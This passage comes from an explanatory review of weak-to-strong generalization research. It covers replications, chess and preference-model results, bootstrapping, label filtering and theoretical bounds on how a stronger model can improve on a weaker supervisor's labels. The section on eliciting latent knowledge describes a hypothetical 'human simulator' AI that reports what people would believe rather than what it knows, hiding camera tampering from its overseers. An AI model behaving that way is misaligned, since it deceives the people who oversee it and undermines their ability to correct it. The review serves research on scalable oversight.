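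This is good evidence that the basic finding does not depend on OpenAI's private models. The confidence loss has much weaker support. It did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

EleutherAI points out that OpenAI's own results show little effect at these sizes. EleutherAI's working guess was that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters. If that is right and compute grows with the square of model size, Llama 3 8B is equivalent to a student with less than a fifty-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It would have about 256 times the compute of its supervisor, compared with ten million times at OpenAI's widest gap. The replication therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the jump from 25% to nearly 80%, which occurred at that widest gap.

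The two sets of scores are also not directly comparable. EleutherAI computed PGR from ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. ROC AUC does not depend on the model's cutoff between yes and no. If the confidence loss helps partly by improving that cutoff, perhaps through its half-and-half threshold, ROC AUC would not capture that benefit.

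EleutherAI tried several other changes, but none gave consistent gains. It had the trained student relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and did this twice. It dropped the 10% of labels that differed most from the predictions of simple classifiers built on the student's internal activations. It also trained the student on those predictions instead of the supervisor's.

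It concluded that ordinary weak-to-strong training might already elicit nearly all of the strong model's existing knowledge about these tasks. On this view, the gap remains because the student also learns something new from correct labels. Elicitation would then already be working well, but a better training method would have little room to close the gap. However, a long run of failures could also mean that nobody had yet found the right method, and later work supports that explanation.

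### Newer models and more varied tests

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues ran a larger replication on 15 of the original tasks. They paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, and trained every student with the confidence loss. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the trained students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. The students gained 3.3 points out of a possible 7.1, a PGR of about 46%.

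Goel and colleagues also question whether elicitation explains the whole gain. Before training, the students scored 75.1%, less than their supervisors, which had already trained on the task. On test questions that the ceiling model got wrong and the supervisor got right, the trained student was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute this to knowledge that only the supervisor had, though on yes-or-no questions some of these correct answers may come from chance variation between training runs. They still consider elicitation important, because the student was right 71.9% of the time when the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right.

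The usual ceiling is too low if the student can learn from its supervisor as well as use knowledge it already had. Goel and colleagues estimate that combining the two sources would raise accuracy to 89.2%. Against that ceiling, the same 3.3-point gain is a PGR of 33%. They also found that students gained more on tasks where their errors overlapped less with the supervisor's. This helps explain why the gain varies so much from task to task, which Burns and colleagues had left open.

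Other replications mostly support the basic finding. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) reports that the student had lower test loss than its supervisor on all four language datasets tested, and that the loss fell further as the student got larger. *EnsemW2S* (2025), which combines several weak models into a better supervisor, reports mixed results on science questions. The PGR passed 100% when GPT-2-medium supervised GPT-2-large, but these models are close in size, so the gap was probably small. When the smallest GPT-2 supervised much larger students, the better supervision did not improve weak-to-strong generalization.

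*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studies how to remove unwanted material from training data, reports a clearer failure. A larger classifier trained on a smaller one's labels outperformed the smaller one at classifying individual tokens (words or pieces of words) but was consistently worse at classifying whole documents. So the student does not always outperform its supervisor even in text classification, where the evidence is strongest.

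Weak supervision also becomes less reliable when the supervisor has to label a different kind of data from what it was trained on. In one text experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, a small model trained on Indian medical exam questions labelled American ones. The paper also introduces RAVEN, a method that trains the student first on examples where several weak supervisors all agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor as the student trains. On text classification, RAVEN reportedly improved on the best alternative method by 57%, though this figure does not measure how much of the gap remained. This setting is closer to the real problem than the original one because human supervisors will often have to judge unfamiliar material, so it is encouraging that a better method helped.

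### Filtering the weak labels

The best recent results come from choosing which weak labels to use. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test with known answers, to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether an answer was correct. They then used the network to select the most trusted labels on five other multiple-choice datasets and trained students on those labels. About 98% of the selected labels were correct.

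The averages for the largest student in each of two model families, in per cent, were:

| | OLMo2 1B supervising 13B | Qwen3 0.6B supervising 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Student before training | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Naive training | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Labels with highest supervisor confidence | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| Labels selected by trust score | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Correct labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

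In five of eight pairings, students trained on the selected labels were statistically indistinguishable from those trained on correct labels, and in one they were significantly better. Selecting by the supervisor's output probabilities made little difference in the two pairings above, much as in OpenAI's Appendix B. The activations seem to contain information about correctness that those probabilities do not.

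In these results, the measured recovery also depends heavily on the starting point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure from the untrained student's score, and find that naive training of the OLMo student recovered 12% of the possible improvement. PGR measures from the supervisor's score, and the same student would have a PGR of 81% before training and 83% after. A high PGR may therefore reflect what the student could already do when prompted, with very little contribution from the weak labels.

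The main limitation is that the method needs correct labels on a related dataset. People could probably provide these for easier versions of many tasks. The researchers trained a trust function on ordinary competition mathematics and applied it to harder problems. Only 69% of the labels it selected were correct, but the students still recovered about 90% of the improvement that correct labels gave. The trust scores became unreliable when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. A developer would therefore need trustworthy answers to questions quite similar to those nobody can check.

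Earlier methods have done much worse on harder tests. Most of them reached a PGR of only about 0.2 on chat, mathematics and coding tasks that Anthropic designed in 2026 to resist memorization and shortcuts.

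## Chess puzzles and human preferences: the weaker results

The results were much weaker outside the language datasets. Students still beat their supervisors in nearly every case, but in chess their advantage shrank as the gap between the models widened, and on the preference data used for ChatGPT it was small throughout. The pessimistic reading relies mostly on the results from these two settings.

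### Chess puzzles

On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that performance gap recovered (PGR) depended heavily on the difference in size between student and supervisor. PGR could exceed 40% when the student was only somewhat larger than its supervisor, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, which is the reverse of the trend on language tasks and unfavorable for superalignment. Accuracy flattened and may even have declined for the largest students.

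The comparison with models that had no puzzle training is more troubling. The pretraining data for the GPT-4 family included chess games between players rated 1800 or higher, written as lists of moves. The researchers wrote each puzzle in the same format, so a model could attempt it *zero-shot* (with no training on puzzles) by continuing the game. Zero-shot accuracy rose with model size, but training on labels from much weaker supervisors made some students less accurate than they had been zero-shot.

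PGR does not show this loss because it measures improvement over the supervisor's score. In a hypothetical example, a supervisor solves 5% of puzzles, the large model solves 30% zero-shot, the student solves 10% and the ceiling model solves 80%. The student's PGR would be about 7%, even though its score fell 20 percentage points in training.

An optimist can reply that a developer would prompt the model instead of training it. But without correct labels, the developer would have trouble knowing whether the prompted or the trained model was better. A prompted model is also doing a slightly different task, since the games in its pretraining data contain the moves that people played, which were often not the best ones.

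The set-up may explain some of the contrast with language tasks. On a balanced yes-or-no task, even a very poor supervisor gets about half its labels right, whereas a poor chess supervisor can be wrong on most puzzles. The chess labels were also single moves with no indication of confidence. The researchers trained chess students for five passes through the data without stopping early, compared with at most two passes on language tasks, which gave the chess students more opportunity to learn their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so it is unclear how much of the poor result is due to chess itself.

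### Bootstrapping

In chess, weak supervision worked only when the student was not much larger than its supervisor, so Burns and colleagues tried reaching large students in several small steps. In this method, called *bootstrapping*, a small model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a larger one still. The researchers used two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, with 50,000 fresh puzzles for each step. PGR improved, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where it had previously levelled off.

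The chess result is encouraging for the alignment plan, which also uses a series of increasingly capable models. However, in preliminary experiments bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on preferences. Burns and colleagues find this intuitive, because wide gaps between supervisor and student had not lowered PGR in those settings, so there was less reason to avoid them.

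This explanation seems incomplete. Suppose a supervisor has 62% accuracy and the next three models have ceilings of 65%, 68% and 71%. If the largest model learns directly from the supervisor with a PGR of 10%, it reaches 62.9%. If each model in the chain recovers 10% of the distance to its own ceiling, the last one reaches 63.7%. Bootstrapping should therefore help a little even if a wide gap between supervisor and student doesn't itself lower PGR. The improvement of less than a percentage point may have been too small to detect, or the later steps may have recovered less than the first because each student passed on mistakes it had learned.

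### ChatGPT preferences

On the preference data, naive fine-tuning usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute.

To turn a language model into a reward model, the researchers replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single score. The model scored each reply separately, and the difference between the two scores gave the probability that the rater preferred the first reply. The student learned to match the supervisor's probabilities in one pass through the data.

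All the accuracies fell between roughly 60% and 72%, so the widest gap was only about ten points. A PGR of 10% on that gap is a gain of one point. In a thousand comparisons, the student would agree with the human rater about ten more times than its supervisor would.

Noise in human preferences is a natural explanation for the low ceiling. People disagree about which of two replies is better, and the same person may choose differently on another day, so even a perfect judge of quality could not predict every choice.

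Random noise does not explain the low PGR. Suppose raters pick the better reply 75% of the time, with the same error rate on every pair. A model that picks the better reply 92% of the time would then agree with the raters 71% of the time, and one that picks it 74% of the time would agree 62% of the time. The noise halves the gap between the models, from 18 points to 9. It also halves the student's gain, so the ratio of gain to gap stays the same, although PGR becomes harder to measure precisely.

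The ceiling model can, however, learn raters' systematic quirks from their labels, such as a preference for longer replies, and part of its advantage then comes from having learned those quirks. Some of what it learns may also be specific to OpenAI's instructions to its raters, which a base model is unlikely to have learned. In both cases the ceiling model is learning something new that weak supervision could not be expected to elicit. This possibility makes the result less damning, but nobody has measured how much of the gap it accounts for.

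### Generative fine-tuning and early stopping

The one remedy that helped with preferences was *generative fine-tuning*. Before training on the weak labels, the student was trained to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the preference data. This text included both good and bad replies, without labels showing which ones the raters had chosen. The idea came from earlier work in which a model trained to predict online reviews developed a clear internal representation of whether a review was positive.

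Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same extra step, so the comparison is fair. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 points, and it also improved when the supervisors received the step.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* acknowledges that the student in the preference experiments may have learned what a good reply looks like from replies its supervisor could not have written, since some came from humans or stronger models. The paper suggests collecting replies only from weaker models in future work. A developer supervising a superhuman model would presumably have no superhuman replies except those the model itself had written.

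Generative fine-tuning combined with a form of early stopping raised PGR to about 30–40%. Students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse as they fitted the supervisor's errors, so the researchers measured accuracy on correct labels throughout training and kept the version of the student that scored highest. Early stopping alone typically added about 5 points of PGR.

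Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" and say it is not a valid method, since a real supervisor would have no correct labels for identifying when the student is most accurate. A developer who had such labels could train on them directly. Choosing the highest of many noisy measurements also slightly overstates the student's accuracy.

A developer might afford a few expensive, trustworthy labels and use them only to decide when to stop training. This could be practical, but it would be a different experiment, and its results would depend on how many such labels were available for the hard cases. The cheating result does show that a better student model existed partway through training. A legitimate stopping rule might find it, but the paper does not provide one for preferences.

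Burns and colleagues describe 30–40% as competitive with the results on language tasks and chess. This is generous, because the preference result used correct labels and most of the others did not. On language tasks, using correct labels in the same way raised the result of naive fine-tuning by 15 points.

### A tractable problem or a failure where it matters

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | ChatGPT preferences |
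|---|---|---|---|
| Typical naive PGR | above 20%; often above 50% for the largest students | near 0 with the smallest supervisors; above 40% for some small gaps | about 10%; almost never above 20% |
| As the student grows | rises | falls | roughly flat |
| Bootstrapping | small improvement | clear improvement | no improvement |
| Most successful other remedy | confidence loss, to nearly 80% at the widest gap | none reported | generative fine-tuning, adding 10–20 points |

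An optimist sees a simple remedy for each type of task. The team found these remedies in one project, without much tuning, and each has a plausible rationale. Early work on a new problem often looks like this, and it would be odd to expect the first attempt to yield one method that solves everything.

A pessimist would point out that the researchers needed a different remedy for each setting and chose among them by checking results against the correct answers. A future developer would have to know in advance which remedy suits the task. Good results on sentiment or reading comprehension also do little to make up for a PGR of 10% on the task closest to alignment.

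The pessimist has the stronger argument about the 2023 methods. Later experiments are a better test of the optimist's claim, which is about future methods.

### Later reward models

Results were more favourable, at least for one family of models, on the six public preference datasets that Le and colleagues used, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a Llama model with one billion parameters to supervise one with eight billion, and did the same with Qwen models of 1.7 and 8 billion. The results of naive training are below, and dividing each gain by its PGR gives the size of the available gap.

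| Dataset | Llama gap (points) | Llama gain | Llama PGR | Qwen gap (points) | Qwen gain | Qwen PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 32% | 3.5 | −3.1 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.2 | 3.1 | 99% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 2.4 | 1.7 | 73% | 0.5 | −0.4 | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2.5 | 3.1 | 123% | 0.9 | 1.5 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.4 | 4.9 | 146% | 0.1 | 0.8 | about 1,000% |
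| RAIL | 1.8 | 1.0 | 56% | 2.7 | −0.5 | −19% |

The Llama students beat their supervisors every time, and on two datasets they also beat the model trained on human labels. Those two results could be due to chance, or the supervisor's probabilities may have smoothed out some of the noise in individual human choices. The Qwen students beat their supervisors on only three datasets, and most of the Qwen gaps were too small for PGR to be informative.

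These results do not overturn OpenAI's. The models were much closer in size than OpenAI's, and the Llama students were assistants already trained on preference data, while OpenAI's students were base models. The Llama students had an easier task because they had already learned what people like in a reply.

Le and colleagues also tested each student on datasets it had not trained on. On average, naive students were 1.0 points below the ceiling on their own dataset and 6.4 points below it on others. Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points, because models trained on human labels also transferred poorly. Their method, which penalizes large changes to the student's internal representations during training, reduced the 1.2 points to about 0.2. These results are encouraging for weak supervision but point to a broader problem with reward models, which seem to learn patterns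 specific to a particular dataset however good the labels are.

### Training a model against weak preferences

Burns and colleagues did not train an assistant against their reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had already documented the danger of doing so, using one reward model as the true standard and another as an imperfect copy of it. Optimizing a policy (the model being trained) against the copy eventually made the policy worse by the true standard. This effect was not noticeably greater for larger policies than for smaller ones.

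The closest test of the missing step comes from Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They reproduced both stages of ordinary assistant training with a weak supervisor in the human's place:

1. A small model learns from correct worked answers, then writes its own answers to new prompts. A larger model trains on these flawed demonstrations.
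2. The larger model writes two answers to each prompt, and a classifier built from the small model picks the better one.
3. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the larger model to make the chosen answers more likely. DPO does the work of RLHF without a separate reward model.
4. The second and third steps repeat for several rounds.

The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The models ranged from 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. After the first step, the larger model beat its supervisor on all three tasks, though it remained well below a model trained on correct demonstrations. So weak-to-strong generalization also occurs when models write answers instead of classifying them.

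The preference stage then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. DPO includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. With a weak penalty, the model overoptimized the unreliable comparisons and got worse, while a strong penalty kept it from unlearning the mistakes it had learned from the demonstrations. When Ye and colleagues replaced the weak judge with one that always chose correctly, DPO worked even from the same flawed starting model.

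The result from Ye and colleagues is the best direct support for the 2023 warning that naive RLHF may scale poorly, but it has limits. They trained the weak judge to tell correct answers from poor answers by a half-trained small model, then asked it to compare two answers from a larger model, which is probably a harder task. They also did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, which might behave differently.

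To fix this, they used the same comparisons to repair the training data. When the judge preferred a model-written answer to the original demonstration, they replaced the demonstration with that answer, then trained a new model on the improved set. This method outperformed DPO on several tasks, including a test in which people working under time limits supervised the 70-billion-parameter model. The result gives the optimistic reading some support, because the same weak judgements were useful when applied differently.

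Other work suggests that weak responses are less of a problem than wrong comparisons. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), preference training on pairs of weak responses can make a model's responses better than either one in a pair, because the difference between the two shows the direction of improvement. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that DPO's performance recovered once the comparisons were correct.

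*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) also uses a difference, between a small model before and after alignment:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, each $\pi$ is the probability that one version of the small model gives that response, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. A response gets a high reward if alignment made the small model more likely to produce it. The large model learns what alignment changed without having to copy the small model's answers. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses a related contrast to get better responses from weak models, then trains the strong model on those responses.

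The strength of the guiding model still matters. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024), small models selected which words and word fragments a 6.9-billion-parameter model should learn from. Using a guide with 1.4 billion parameters gave results 1.84% better than using one with 410 million, and 9.15% better than using one with 70 million.

### Reasoning and longer tasks

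Results on generative tasks are mixed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trained strong models on the action sequences of weak ones in simulated online shopping (WebShop) and household tasks (AlfWorld). The students consistently beat their supervisors. When the researchers arranged the weak model's attempts in a tree and searched it for the best combinations, the student's average reward was 11.6% and 11.7% higher than that of a conventionally fine-tuned strong model. But in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models. Ye and colleagues saw gains in mathematics, so the outcome probably depends on the models and the training method.

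The most systematic study of reasoning is *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), by Rahman, Shen and colleagues, including Izmailov from the 2023 team. They used reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each problem several times and is rewarded when its final answer matches the label. They corrupted some of the labels by replacing them with the model's own most common wrong answer.

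Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of labels wrong as they did with correct labels. In mathematics and science, Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong labels, while Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. Qwen models also got worse from 50% on graph puzzles. For Llama in mathematics, the training reward followed almost the same path regardless of how many labels were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorizing answers.

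The model's tolerance of 70% wrong labels is only moderately good evidence for weak supervision. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model had solved at least once in 16 attempts, so training could elicit an ability it already had. They also cite earlier findings that random rewards can sometimes match correct ones, in which case something other than the labels may drive the improvement.

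Rewards that needed no labels did worse. Rewarding a model for its own certainty led to collapse in every setting. Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers helped only when the model was specialized in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved in science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, converging on a single output, which maximized agreement.

The outcome depended largely on what a model had learned beforehand. Rahman and colleagues took a Llama base model with three billion parameters, trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model could then learn from only eight problems, from majority votes, and from labels that were 70% wrong. The standard Llama assistant had failed to learn in all three cases. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning did not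 have this effect. But the researchers had kept only worked solutions that reached the correct answer, so this remedy for weak supervision required a lot of strong supervision.

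## Whether the student copies its supervisor's mistakes

In most of these experiments the student did better than its labels, so it can't have copied all of its supervisor's mistakes. A superhuman model trained on human judgements might copy far more of its supervisors' mistakes. It will probably have been trained on a vast amount of human writing and be very good at predicting what people say, so it could learn to give the answer a person would give even when it has the information to give a better one. Burns and colleagues call this disanalogy with their experiments imitation saliency.

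### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu raised this objection before the experiment, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Its reporter answers people's questions about what is happening and can draw on everything the predictor has worked out. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera, the predictor has to take that into account to predict the footage correctly. People watching the video would see only a safe diamond, so they need the reporter to tell them about the tampering.

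Developers can train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to know what happened. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out about the scene and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the same video and actions, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers about every scene that people understand. When tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports it, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

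With perfect labels, the human simulator and the direct translator would do equally well in training. Any mistake in the labels favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator doesn't. If raters predictably mislabel 2 scenes in 100, a perfect human simulator matches all 100 labels and a perfect direct translator matches 98. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, since they think the problem is serious enough without them. Weak-to-strong training has mistakes throughout its labels, so it should favour simulation more strongly.

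The argument shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method would fail. They also find it plausible at first sight that the reporter would answer honestly, because translating what the predictor already represents may be the most natural way to answer.

Still, it is hard to find a simple remedy that survives scrutiny. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from the organization behind the 2021 report, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward without becoming any more honest, by using that state as a source of randomness to choose among the things a person might believe.

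### How much the 2023 students copied

With unlimited training data, naive fine-tuning should turn the student into a perfect copy of its supervisor. The 2023 students had limited data and trained on it only briefly, so it wasn't obvious in advance how much they would copy.

Students close in size to their supervisors usually improved throughout training. Students with much weaker supervisors often got worse partway through, as on the preference data, and Burns and colleagues found that this decline began well before the end of the first pass through the data. Overfitting normally means memorizing particular examples, which would not explain a decline on new questions before the student has seen any example twice. These students seem to have learned a general pattern in their supervisors' mistakes.

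The confidence loss reduced this problem on language tasks. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, using correct labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 points with naive fine-tuning but by only about 5 with the confidence loss, because the loss had already prevented much of the damage.

The researchers also measured *agreement*, the share of test questions on which the student and supervisor give the same answer. With naive fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on all three kinds of task and at all model sizes. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student gives the same answer as the supervisor on 85. At most 70 of those 85 answers can be right, so the two models share at least 15 mistakes, which is half of the supervisor's 30.

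Some shared mistakes would occur without any copying, because a hard question can mislead both models. The replication by Goel and colleagues separates the two causes better. It includes results for questions that the supervisor got wrong but the ceiling model, which is the same size as the student and trained on good labels, got right. On those questions, the student repeated the supervisor's answer 28.1% of the time. The student was trained with the confidence loss, which in the 2023 experiments reduced agreement mainly on the supervisor's mistakes. In a handful of the most successful cases in 2023, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

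Burns and colleagues' most encouraging finding is that larger students consistently agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes. One would expect the opposite, because a larger model has more capacity to fit its labels, including the mistakes. The researchers suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors from limited data, and they cite similar observations from earlier research on training one model to match another's predictions.

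An optimist could extrapolate this trend and expect superhuman models to copy very few of their supervisors' mistakes. But the trend may depend on the supervisor being a small language model. GPT-4's pretraining didn't specifically teach it to predict a smaller model's misjudgements, whereas predicting human text constantly involves predicting human ones. Larger models are better at predicting human misjudgements, so the trend could reverse when the supervisors are people. Burns and colleagues draw the same distinction.

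### Errors that are easy or hard to reproduce

In Appendix E, Burns and colleagues tested what happens when copying is easy. The supervisors and students were linear classifiers trained on a mid-sized model's internal activations for SciQ, a set of science questions. Each supervisor could use only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 numbers in each activation vector, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the extra numbers a weight of zero.

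The supervisors were about 58% to 85% accurate, and the students were not substantially more accurate. The students agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the data were finite and training slightly penalized large weights.

Next, the researchers randomly flipped some correct labels until they were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these were substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. Finally, the researchers combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels from the 300-number supervisor, which was about 80% accurate. The student ended up close to that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

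The pattern of errors can matter more than their number. For example, suppose the labels are 70% correct, the questions come in ten types, and the student has to learn one rule for each type.

If the mistakes are scattered at random, about 70% of the labels for each type support the correct rule. The majority is right about 92% of the time with 11 labels per type, and more than 99.99% of the time with 101. The student can therefore learn all ten rules from labels that are wrong 30% of the time.

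If instead the labels are always right for seven types and always wrong for the other three, every label for those three types supports the wrong rule. A student that learns from labels alone will get 70% of questions right, however many labels it has. It could do better only by using prior knowledge, for instance if it recognizes the seven correct rules as part of a familiar concept that also covers the other three types.

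The mistakes of real supervisors, human or machine, are probably somewhere between these extremes. To see how much their pattern matters for language models, the researchers created several sets of labels with the same accuracy as a real weak supervisor's. They chose which correct labels to flip in five ways:

- at random;
- on the longest questions;
- on the shortest questions;
- on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident;
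- on the questions where the ceiling model was most confidently right.

PGR varied widely between the sets of labels, although all were equally accurate. With labels from a real weak supervisor, the student often improved for a while before it began to fit the mistakes. When the mistakes were on the longest questions, it fitted them much sooner, since length is an easy pattern to learn. When the mistakes were random, it often kept improving throughout training.

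These results are a reason not to judge supervision by its accuracy alone. A team that finds its raters are 90% accurate still needs to know whether their errors are slips or come from a shared misconception.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added to every prompt a sentence that gave the weak supervisor's label as the speaker's opinion and asked what the student thought. The student could then fit the labels perfectly just by repeating that opinion.

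| | Original tasks, average PGR | Weak label in the prompt, average PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

Weak-to-strong generalization almost disappeared. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average benefit had an uncertainty of 0.108, so it isn't clearly above zero. This failure is understandable because the loss reinforces repetition if the student learns to repeat the supervisor's opinion early in training.

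An optimist can fairly object that no developer would put the rater's verdict in the prompt. A future model would have to predict the verdict, which is harder than reading it, and it would sometimes be wrong. But the better a model predicts people, the closer its situation is to the one tested here. The experiment does not show where between 0.8 and 0.046 a model trained on human labels would fall.

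### Why a student can improve on its labels

Theoretical work reaches a similar conclusion from the other direction. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

where *misfit* is how far the trained student's answers still are from the weak labels. All three quantities are average squared differences. The student improves by at least as much as it fails to fit its labels.

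Suppose the correct answer to an input is twice the input, and the student can learn only rules that multiply the input by a fixed number. The supervisor has learned to multiply by 2.5 and add 1.5. The student trains on the supervisor's answers and finds the multiplier that fits them best, which is 2.5.

| Input | Correct answer | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |

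The supervisor's average squared error is (1 + 4)/2, or 2.5. The student differs from the supervisor by 1.5 on both inputs, so the misfit is 2.25. By the theorem, the student's error can be at most 2.5 − 2.25, or 0.25, which is exactly its error here. Of the supervisor's two mistakes, the student copied only the one it could represent, the wrong multiplier, and dropped the added 1.5.

The theorem needs four conditions:

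- The task is to predict a number, with squared error as the measure.
- The student keeps its internal representations fixed and chooses from a *convex* set of functions on top of them. Convex means that the set also contains every weighted average of its members, as the set of all linear functions does.
- The correct answer is one of the functions that the student can choose.
- The student finds the best possible fit to the supervisor over the whole range of data, beyond the training sample.

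Charikar and colleagues also prove a version without the last two conditions, but it has extra error terms that shrink as the student's representations improve and the amount of data grows. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* extends the result to classification, which includes OpenAI's yes-or-no tasks. It also weakens the convexity condition by combining several strong models, with an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows. Neither condition on the student's functions describes full fine-tuning of a language model well, because full fine-tuning also changes the model's internal representations.

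The extra error terms matter in practice. In one experiment, Charikar and colleagues had very small models supervise a larger one in predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat. With the best supervisor, the simple formula gave a limit of 0.90 on the student's error, but the actual error was 1.07. The formula still correctly identified which of eight supervisors would produce the best student. To use it this way, a developer needs some correct labels to measure each supervisor's true error.

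Disagreement can also be a sign that the student is doing worse than its supervisor. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised, misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same happened without a swap when they gave both models too little pretraining data, because the larger one then learned worse representations. So a developer can't tell from disagreement alone whether the student is correcting the supervisor or failing to learn from it.

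The theorem gives optimists a reason for the gain that doesn't require correct labels or a special training method. Pessimists can point out that if the student can reproduce its supervisor exactly, the misfit is zero and so is the guaranteed improvement. This is the situation in the first Appendix E experiment and, if the human simulator argument is right, in the future problem.

### Correct neighbours and missing labels

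*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains the gain differently. In its analysis, the supervisor may label some examples wrongly and leave others unlabelled. A good student corrects the wrong labels (*pseudolabel correction*) and does well on the kinds of example the supervisor never labels (*coverage expansion*).

Both effects depend on similar examples. Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". It will mislabel a favourable review that calls the villain horrible, but it will label many close paraphrases of that review correctly. If the student usually gives paraphrases the same answer, learning the wrong label would make it get many of those paraphrases wrong too, so it fits the supervisor's labels better overall by ignoring the wrong one.

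Lang and colleagues measure this with a number $c$, which is high when wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours. If the supervisor's error rate within a class is $\alpha$ and the student always treats neighbours alike, one of their bounds becomes

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{disagreement with the weak labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

provided that the disagreement is not too large. Take a supervisor that is wrong 20% of the time and a student that disagrees with it 15% of the time. If $c$ is 0.9, the student's error is at most 8%. If $c$ is 0.5, the bound is 20%, so it promises no improvement on the supervisor.

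They tested the idea on IMDb film reviews with this two-word supervisor. On negative reviews, where they estimated $c$ at 0.85, the supervisor's error was 11% and the student's was 4%. On positive reviews, where the estimate was 0.50, the supervisor's error was 33% and the student's was 35%. The student also did much better than chance on reviews that contained neither word, with errors of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. These are the worst results from five training runs, so typical results may have been somewhat better.

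This is a small test, but the failure on positive reviews is informative because the same student, trained in the same way, corrected one kind of mistake and kept another, as the theory predicted. The outcome also depends on what the student can represent. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could learn the two-word rule perfectly and not improve on it at all.

For superalignment, coverage expansion may be the more useful effect, because people could decline to label cases they don't understand. The theory then applies only if those cases resemble ones people can judge. A long program made of familiar parts might, but a new kind of deception is less likely to.

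### When more data helps and when it hurts

Two 2025 papers seem to disagree about whether large amounts of weakly labelled data are good for the student.

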